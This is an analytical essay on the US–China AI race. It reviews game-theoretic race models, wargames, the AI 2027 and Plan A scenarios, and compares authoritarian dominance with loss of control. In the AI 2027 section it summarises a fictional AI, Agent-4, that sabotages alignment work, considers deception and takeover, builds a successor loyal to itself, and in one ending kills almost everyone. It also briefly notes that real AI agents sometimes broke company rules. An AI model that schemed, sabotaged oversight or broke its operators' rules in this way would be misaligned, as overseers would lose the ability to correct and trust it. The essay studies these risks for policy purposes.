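A government that thinks its risk of losing control is 10% can coherently talk about winning. It is taking a gamble, and Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state concerned with its own survival would take it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that decisive evidence about how hard alignment is can't exist until much more capable systems do. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it also makes it hard to prove to a sceptical government that the risk is close to 100%. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, by 80,000 Hours, lists critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, including one titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

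Countries can also gain a great deal from AI that is far less capable than superintelligence. Such systems can be useful even when they are somewhat misaligned. In 2026, for example, AI agents were useful to companies even though they sometimes broke those companies' rules. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence.

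One contributor to *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong discussion, observes that steady economic and military gains can look like even more reason to race than a decisive advantage does. That is understandable if the gains come without much danger. But a state would also lose less by coming second than if the winner gained a decisive advantage, so steady gains are a reason to compete but only a weak reason to accept a higher risk of losing control. A lead might be worth even less if AI mainly put destructive power into more hands, a possibility that experts consider in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

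Aschenbrenner argues, in *The Free World Must Prevail* and elsewhere, that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. This argument is stronger if the risk is moderate and extra work can reduce it, but it doesn't rebut Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that nobody has a method that would work, however carefully a country applied it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. If that is right, the United States has time to be careful, but it also has less need to hurry.

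In 2023, a year before *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the country that solves alignment may win the race because of it. He thought the public would not let a company release a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as regulators would not approve a drug with similar risks. He expected frightening demonstrations to provoke a clumsy but intense reaction, much as the early spread of covid led to lockdowns within weeks. A company that couldn't convince people its system was safe would be unable to use it, so he concluded that even someone who cared only about beating China should spend much more on alignment.

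Aschenbrenner's argument may well hold for products that companies sell to the public, but it is less convincing for the systems that matter most to the dominance argument. A laboratory can use AI to design better AI without releasing anything, and a government can develop weapons in secret. Neither would need public approval, and a government afraid of losing might proceed with a system whose safety was still in doubt. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest while development is open and voters or regulators can stop it, but a race tends to make development more secret.

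The case against racing is stronger if the risk of losing control would be high even without a race. Suppose again that somebody will build superintelligence, that either country would face the same risk of losing control, and that domination by the rival is half as bad as losing control. Suppose also that racing raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, but makes the technology more dangerous whoever wins. If the initial risk is 10%, racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 15 percentage points to that risk. If the initial risk is 90%, the limit is less than 2 points. Including the possibilities of war and of tyranny at home would lower both limits.

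Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that racing makes no sense if misalignment is nearly certain. It makes almost as little sense if AI becomes superintelligent too quickly for engineers to test and correct it. If the risk is moderate and progress is slower, a state can benefit from being ahead, and it has to decide how much danger to accept for each additional month of lead.

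## Game-theoretic models of the race

How much danger a state should accept for a longer lead depends partly on its rival, which faces the same question. Game theory studies such choices mathematically. A theorist writes down what each side can do and how much it values each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody, because two states may each choose the best response to the other and still run a risk that both would have made sacrifices to avoid.

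### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes a hypothetical race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016.

Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

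A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. A reckless team can therefore overtake a much more skilled one when *µ* is small, but the more skilled team usually wins when *µ* is large.

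Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for three states of knowledge. Two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 illustrate how the solutions differ.

In the first case, neither team knows any capability, even its own, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*µ*, which is 0.005. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so this raises its expected payoff by at most 0.005. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore never benefits a team, so both teams take every precaution. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is *µ*/(*e* × *n*), up to the maximum of 1.

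In another case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team has little hope unless it takes more risk. In equilibrium each team sets its safety at *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *c*/2 in this example.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's choice of safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by ∆ and chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − ∆, so winning is worth less than *s* − ∆ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than ∆/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to ∆/*e*, or chooses full safety if ∆/*e* is above 1.

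The table gives the probability of disaster for a close race, for an uneven race, and on average when the two competitors' capabilities are drawn at random.

| Capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The more capable team wins in each of these cases, and it would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution, so cutting corners only adds danger. But in the close race with full knowledge, the leader can't become more careful on its own, because the follower would then overtake it.

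With two teams, halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the average risk from 33% to 19% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% when each also knows the other's. Adding competitors raises the risk. With five teams at full enmity, it is 60% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67% in the other two settings. This matters for the American side of the race because several American companies compete with one another as well as with China.

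### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues had not expected more information to increase the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader takes large risks if the second-place team is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. The risk of disaster falls in both cases as skill becomes more important (higher *µ*), but it falls much faster when knowledge is private. With two teams and full enmity, a disaster is 1.25 times as likely with shared knowledge as with private knowledge at *µ* = 2, and about seven times as likely at *µ* = 10 (9.7% against 1.3%).

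"Racing to the Precipice" suggested that teams might do well to keep their knowledge secret when enmity is high, but warned that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust. It considered complete ignorance close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers who release one model after another now know much better where they stand.

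The warning about information assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. The state with the better performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. The parameter *m*, called the decisiveness of the race, measures how reliably a small edge in performance wins, not how much power the winner gains. With a gap of 0.2, the better performer wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 77% of the time if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one, in which the better performer always wins.

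Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because states have little reason to sacrifice safety for an advantage that probably won't matter. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Below that, shared knowledge is safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close gain too little from recklessness to abandon their precautions.

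So the case for secrecy holds only in races where small edges reliably win, meaning *m* is high. The paper predicts that *m* will be low while researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is a further step along a known path. If developers are right that more computing power reliably produces better AI, *m* may be high in today's race, which is the more dangerous case, but nobody has measured it.

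One historical illustration in the paper is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the United States was far behind. The United States responded with a rapid build-up instead of giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The episode fits the idea that a state will take risks if it believes it is weak and can't check. But it is weak evidence for the model, because the cases were chosen to illustrate it. The dangers also differ, since the main danger of a missile build-up was war, while the disaster in the model comes from faulty technology.

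Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the game in a way that fits AI particularly well, by letting the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. In the original game only the winner can cause a disaster, but a laboratory can lose control of a system during testing, long before anyone has won. In the extended game both sides take less care, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. If neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and the two sides' precautions count equally, their formula gives a safety level 45% lower than in the original game, provided the original level was below the maximum.

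### When a lead makes the race safer

The formula for shared knowledge somewhat supports the argument that a lead gives the leader time for alignment. At full enmity, the leader can choose a level of safety up to the size of its lead. But this assumes the follower gives up when it can't profitably overtake, and a follower with some chance of success may prefer to gamble.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models that possibility as a game played over many rounds. In every round, each of two states has some chance of moving up a level in its knowledge of a dangerous technology. In each round they can also wait, deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third and highest level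 can deploy the technology without any risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a tie is safer than a gap if the states are bitter enemies and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Such a laggard immediately deploys technology it barely understands, because waiting would probably mean losing. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. A less hostile or less capable laggard doesn't deploy the risky technology unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer.

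In this model, a longer American lead over China could raise or lower the risk, depending on how China responds. A lead so long that China gives up racing would be safe, but one that leaves China behind, frightened and still able to gamble may be worse than no lead at all. More enmity between the two countries raises the risk whenever it has an effect.

Better safety knowledge can also raise the overall risk. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of a disaster at each attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. Safety research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could lead both states to deploy a version they had been holding back. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough that both sides deploy anyway, the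 effect disappears and every further improvement reduces the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they are already willing to take the risk.

This result complicates the case for rivals sharing what they learn about alignment, which Rendall and colleagues favour. In the model, sharing a method that nearly solves alignment looks beneficial. Sharing a small improvement could be harmful if only fear of the technology was holding the rival back, but it would do little harm between states that are already racing as fast as they can.

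Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader hoping to use its advantage to impose safety rules might therefore act too soon or too late.

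These models offer little help in deciding whether a state should speed up to gain a lead. Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, assign capability at random before the game starts. In the game by Stafford and colleagues, knowledge grows at a fixed average rate that neither side can change. The models compare being ahead with being level, and leave out the risk a country takes by hurrying to get ahead. Their results apply more directly to a lead gained by chance or by a head start.

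### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the models so far, both sides compete for a prize they both want. Other theorists ask whether two states would want to compete at all if each were sure the other would hold back.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that the argument for racing against a careless rival has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. The post disputes that the AI race fits this pattern.

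Katzke and Futerman dispute it too. They think AI presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Their table gives payoffs of 10,10 when both hold back, 1,1 when both race, and 2,0 or 0,2 when only one races. This is a trust dilemma only if the first number in each pair is the column player's payoff. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

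The third column below shows their payoffs from one state's point of view. The fourth column shows the same payoffs with one number changed, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

| Our choice | Rival's choice | Our payoff in the trust dilemma | Our payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Race | Holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Race | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 |

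Whether a government faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how much it values racing alone. A government that expects to keep control of superintelligence, avoid a war over it and remain a democracy may prefer a solo victory to a world in which nobody builds it. It is then in a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance that China won't race would persuade it to stop. If it expects loss of control, war or the end of its democracy to spoil the victory, it is in a trust dilemma, and that assurance might be enough.

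How much assurance a state needs that its rival will hold back depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Let *r* be the probability that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10*r* and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), so a state should hold back if *r* is above 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that verification of an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

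In an example elsewhere in their paper, however, an American government chooses to race. It believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China will build one with 20% probability if America doesn't. It counts Chinese superintelligence as a catastrophe whether or not China controls it. Racing therefore carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and holding back carries a 20% chance. The government would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This is still a trust dilemma, since the government would gladly stop if China were certain to do the same, but it needs very good verification. A China hawk can accept Katzke and Futerman's description of the game and still favour racing.

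They also suggest that two states might trust each other simply by showing that they are rational. This is too hopeful, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium in a trust dilemma, and two perfectly rational states can stay stuck in it if each expects the other to race.

### RAND's condition

In a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when each game applies. The report is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, but they don't claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

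Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents all the added danger, including misaligned AI, misuse and war.

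A country that accelerates alone from the baseline gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, accelerating alone brings a gain of 0.3 × 80 = 24, before the cost.

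| Who accelerates | Our payoff if *c* = 10 | Our payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 60 |
| Only we do | 74 | 54 |
| Both do | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival does | 26 | 6 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but when *c* is 30, each prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it. If a government thinks acceleration adds no danger, *c* is zero and both countries get 60 whether or not they race, so there is no dilemma.

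The same algebra shows why fear of authoritarian dominance makes restraint harder. Suppose the loser's payoff is −100 instead of 20, because the winner would dominate it for good. The gain from accelerating alone rises to 60, so even a cost of 30 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. (Abraham and colleagues assume that the loser still gains something, but their condition depends only on the difference between *A* and *B*.)

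In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country always accelerates if its rival does, because the first country to accelerate is assumed to bring on the whole cost *c* and the second adds nothing to it. If a second racer made the danger worse, the conclusion could change. In the example, a country facing an accelerating rival gains 24 by accelerating too, so if that added more than 24 to the cost, it would do better to keep to the baseline. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. It matters a great deal because "they will race anyway" is one of the main arguments for racing.

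The cost *c* also represents human extinction poorly. The model subtracts it from the first country's gain, as if the country kept that gain after a disaster, but extinction would leave no one to benefit from being first. Armstrong and colleagues handle this better by giving everyone a payoff of zero after a disaster.

In a second version, the race has many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With *c* at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a country holds to the baseline if doing so earns it at least 1.6 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating alone would. With a 50% chance, the difference must be at least 14.

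The slower pace probably would not earn more, since companies expect to profit from releasing better models sooner. The condition is easier to meet if countries can respond to each other. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. If AGI is far enough away, this threat maintains restraint as long as mutual restraint earns more than mutual acceleration. The threat works only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

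*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, extends a series of such games to risks that accumulate, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that accumulating risk could create conditions for cooperation against that spread.

### Where the payoffs come from

Theorists choose the payoffs in all these games, and nobody can measure the real ones. No experiment can reveal *c* before somebody builds AGI. The value of *e* depends on how bad a rival's victory would be, which people estimate from history and political judgement. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of *e* above 1, so their results don't cover a government that would prefer a disaster to its enemy's victory.

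Game-theoretic models of the race are useful for locating disagreements. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is a quantitative claim that the gain from racing alone exceeds the extra danger. Critics can question how much acceleration raises the chance of winning, how much worse second place is than first, and how much danger haste adds. The second question is mostly about politics and the third is about engineering, so evidence that settled one could leave the other unanswered.

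A government acts on the danger it perceives, which may differ from the actual danger. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team knows exactly how safe its own system is, so a team that overestimates its system's safety will take more risk than their model predicts.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way. If they don't, convincing only one of them of the danger achieves little. Suppose, in the earlier example, that China puts the harm from acceleration at 30 and the United States puts it at 10. China would keep to the baseline if the United States did, but the United States accelerates whatever China does. Knowing this, China accelerates too, because it expects a payoff of 30 from accelerating and only 6 from keeping to the baseline.

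## Wargames and written scenarios

In a wargame, unlike in a formal model, people play the governments and companies and decide for themselves what is worth risking, so the result can surprise the designers. The designers still decide what the players know, what their actions can achieve and how dangerous the technology is, and many results stem from those decisions.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI that a small group of researchers began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. This is early work, and most of it predates the current generation of AI. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. Players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups.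 Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI already. At least 39 games included players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, each team takes two policy actions of its own invention, such as a treaty or a blockade, and divides its research effort among capability and safety projects. It can keep its moves secret. The teams act at once, and a facilitator works out the consequences, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that deploys it has to roll dice to determine whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system is enough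 to cause a bad ending for everybody.

Play usually became a race. Companies almost always raced one another when all research was public. Governments backed their own companies in most games, and in a large minority the two states competed directly. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement in secret.

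In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked once it learned that the leader was about to finish its project. It might launch a cyberattack to halt the project or steal the results, but some players used military force, including nuclear weapons in a few games. Military conflict never improved the ending. Careful safety work didn't protect the leader either, because the side behind feared living permanently under its adversary's values, however well the AI obeyed.

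Katzke and Futerman think such an attack is more likely than Rendall and colleagues do. The games can't settle this, because every player was told in the rules that the technology would transform the world. The games are some evidence of what governments might do once they believe that, but not of whether they will believe it in time.

The leading teams also took risks. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly told the team about to deploy that it could wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players cared about AI safety and had argued for it earlier in the game. This counts against the hope that a leader will use its lead to work on alignment. But deployment often came on the last turn, when there was little left to wait for, and a failed roll had no consequences for the players outside the game.

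Games went better when the two states coordinated, for instance by sharing safety research or agreeing on common regulation, and when players paused before the last level of technology to check that their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good ending often also requires each side to guarantee the other's form of government, since this removes the trailing side's main reason to attack. They say they don't know what would stop a winner from breaking such a promise. Even when everyone kept an agreement, the players usually still had to roll the dice at the end.

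### What the rules decided

The game's design made some of these results close to inevitable. The designers made companies outrun governments unless governments acted early, so governments predictably spent most games catching up. Several teams often reached the final technology on the same turn, but the facilitator could bring rivals level by announcing that someone had independently discovered a breakthrough, so those ties are weak evidence of how large a real lead would be. The chance of misalignment came from dice and the facilitator's judgement.

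The rules did not require anyone to cheat on a treaty, attack a leader or refuse to wait, so these choices are more informative. It is harder to say how often players made them, because the facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They mostly report that something happened in "most" or "quite a few" games, without giving a count. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the study. They disclose all of this and would like other teams to build and run similar games.

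The biggest problem is that most of the players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. Their portrayals of China are therefore evidence of how such people imagine it. Over the years the facilitators became more accepting of a Chinese victory, partly because players portrayed China as more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about safety.

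The facilitators' other argument, which does not depend on who played, is that losing the race would still be far better than a global catastrophe if Western countries kept their autonomy and values. A China hawk can agree and still doubt that Beijing would let those countries keep their autonomy.

### Crisis games at RAND

RAND has since run many more games in a different format. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs in about a year, using nine different crises, and the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* at RAND now says it has run hundreds. Participants play the president's most senior security advisers and have two hours to recommend an American response to a crisis caused by advanced AI. The 52 runs took more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 people per run.

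Two RAND reports, both titled *Infinite Potential*, each cover a single simulated crisis. One covers Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), and the other covers four runs of Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The participants include policymakers, researchers and people from industry, so the exercises can show how US officials might reason under pressure. The exercises are less useful for judging a race. All the participants play the American side, so no Chinese team responds to the committee's recommendations, and a single meeting is too short for anyone to gain a lead or use one.

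In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, spent a day working through AI scenarios with the think tank CIGI. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, but called its findings preliminary.

### AI 2027

A written scenario is weaker evidence than a wargame because its writers choose every side's moves. Detail makes a scenario more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely to happen exactly as written.

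The best-known scenario about the race is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted American chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The scenario's leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, automates its own research. By September 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. The Chinese project, DeepCent, is two months behind. Such a short lead matters so much in the story because two months at Agent-4's pace could bring about eight years of ordinary progress.

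OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence is circumstantial. In October, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that a pause could give China the lead. The story then splits into two versions, and the committee votes six to four in each.

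| | The committee continues | The committee slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 | Researchers catch it lying and shut it down |
| The American lead | Three months in November 2027 | Gone by December 2027 |
| Diplomacy | China offers large concessions for a pause, and the United States refuses | China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war, but the two sides agree on nothing |
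| Ending | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People keep control of AI, but a small committee holds most of the power |

In the *AI 2027* slowdown, OpenBrain appears at first to use its lead successfully to make AI safer. It brings in outside researchers and builds a less capable system whose reasoning people can read. The new system speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. In January 2028 the company has a successor that is aligned and more capable.

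But the two-month lead runs out before that happens. The United States stays in the contest only because the president forces five other American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times China's. In this story, the added computing power gives OpenBrain time for alignment that the lead alone would not have given it. The slowdown also works only because China doesn't go to war in December, when it fears the Americans are about to take a permanent lead.

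The scenario can't show whether the committee was right to slow down, because its writers made Agent-4 misaligned. They explain why they expect this, but they also say there is no consensus about what goals such systems would have, and that their story would be more hopeful if AI systems still reasoned in readable English. Readers know that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the committee has to decide without knowing. Someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 10% would need to know what happens in the other 90% of cases, where continuing might keep China behind with little harm, but the scenario has no branch for those cases.

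The writers also conclude that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. That may well be true, but the story is not evidence for it, because they chose what happens in it.

*AI 2027* presents its race ending as more likely than its slowdown ending. The writers started with the race ending because it seemed most plausible to them. They explain in a footnote that the slowdown ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. That ending depends on people catching Agent-4, and in another note they say it is very plausible that nobody would. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

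They have revised other parts since. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for fully automated coding by a year and a half, and in December they replaced a graph because they had generated its curve incorrectly. Slower progress would give the committee more time to gather evidence, but also give China more time to catch up.

The size and source of the lead matter too. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind, so it has even less lead time than in *AI 2027*. CFG, a European think tank, writes several scenarios with different assumptions about the speed of progress and the concentration of power. This makes it easier to see which assumption produces which ending, but it doesn't show which assumption is true.

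### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out what Kokotajlo's team thinks governments should do. The team calls this Plan A and describes it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

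In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, calls joint regulation of AI the scenario's linchpin. In the scenario, the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029 that bans runaway intelligence explosions, and they share enough information about their research to check on each other. AI stays at about the level of the best human experts until 2035. A formal pause follows until 2040, while researchers work on alignment. Life still changes very quickly, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work.

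The plan needs an American government that is willing to sign a deal while it is ahead. Kokotajlo's team had imagined the opposite in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's leaders answer China's offer of a pause with "Why stop when we are winning?" and the president agrees. In Plan A, AI becomes the main political issue before the 2028 election, and the public's fear makes a deal possible. The team considers this plausible enough to aim for, but the scenario assumes the political will without showing that it will exist.

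The two governments also need to be able to detect cheating. A note in *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden data centre with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research about 5% as fast. At that rate, a government that cheated would make about three months of unrestricted progress during a five-year pause. In the scenario, the leading project goes from Agent-4 to superintelligence in about the same time. Inspectors would therefore have to find even fairly small secret projects, or the permitted projects would have to stay well ahead of them.

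Some readers asked why governments with this much political will could not simply dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. But if the agreement behind a longer halt broke down before anyone had solved alignment, the race would resume where it had stopped. Plan A is meant to reduce that danger by letting some progress continue under supervision, but it too would fail if one side left before 2040. Alexander asks critics whether they have a vision of where their own policies lead and, if so, whether it is as good as Plan A. That is a fair way to compare proposals, but the best proposal may still be unlikely to happen.

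Alignment takes about three months in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* and about ten years in Plan A. The team never recommended the shorter period, and neither figure comes from an experiment or a game. The difference matters for policy because a country might gain three months from a lead over its rivals, but it would need an agreement with them to get ten years.

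## Comparing authoritarian dominance with loss of control

How long a country should delay advanced AI to work on alignment depends partly on how bad it would be if a rival developed the technology first. Scientists on the American atomic bomb project faced a similar comparison during the Second World War. Their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, travelled to Michigan to warn a senior colleague, the physicist Arthur Compton, that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea and set the planet alight. Compton later recalled thinking that he would rather accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

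Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains that Oppenheimer and Compton feared a German bomb, and saw no option but to press ahead while their colleagues calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had set a limit of three in a million, above which the project would stop. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, said there had never been such a limit, because ignition was impossible. The calculations showed that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Nautilus also points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much she learned by interviewing him.

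In his remark, Compton ranks two outcomes, but he doesn't say how large a chance of the worse one is worth taking to avoid the other. He never had to decide, because calculations showed that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" meant that communist rule was worse than death. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the same attitude could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. The paper contrasts this with the limit Arthur Compton supposedly set on the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, about three in a million. A 10% chance is more than 30,000 times as high.

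Officials could take that gamble without believing the slogan. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which military leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. They may well choose the autonomous weapons. At those odds, the gamble makes sense to anyone who thinks defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. So people who agree with Compton about which outcome is worse can still disagree about whether to race.

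### Survival, freedom and suffering

Loss of control is the worse outcome for survival if it ends in extinction, because an authoritarian victory would leave most people alive, though perhaps not everyone. Compton described a German victory as slavery, but it would have meant death for Jews and others whom the Nazis meant to exterminate.

After a loss of control, an AI with no use for people might still leave some of them alive in a world they had no say in. They would be no freer than a dictator's subjects. Valuing freedom above life is therefore a poor reason to prefer loss of control to foreign rule, though it is a better reason to take a gamble that might avoid both.

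The comparison is closest when the two outcomes are judged by the suffering they would cause. An AI indifferent to people might kill them as a side effect of something else, and nobody would suffer afterwards, whereas a ruler might want to punish people and could keep them alive to do it.

We can only guess how much people would suffer under a Chinese superintelligence. One hopeful argument is that a government nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from criticism. If small drones could stop an armed rebel before he hurt anyone, the police would have less reason to read everyone's messages. AI might also plan an economy well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine in China around 1960. But secure dictatorships have seldom relaxed very far, and the freedom to criticize a government is worth less when the criticism can't change anything.

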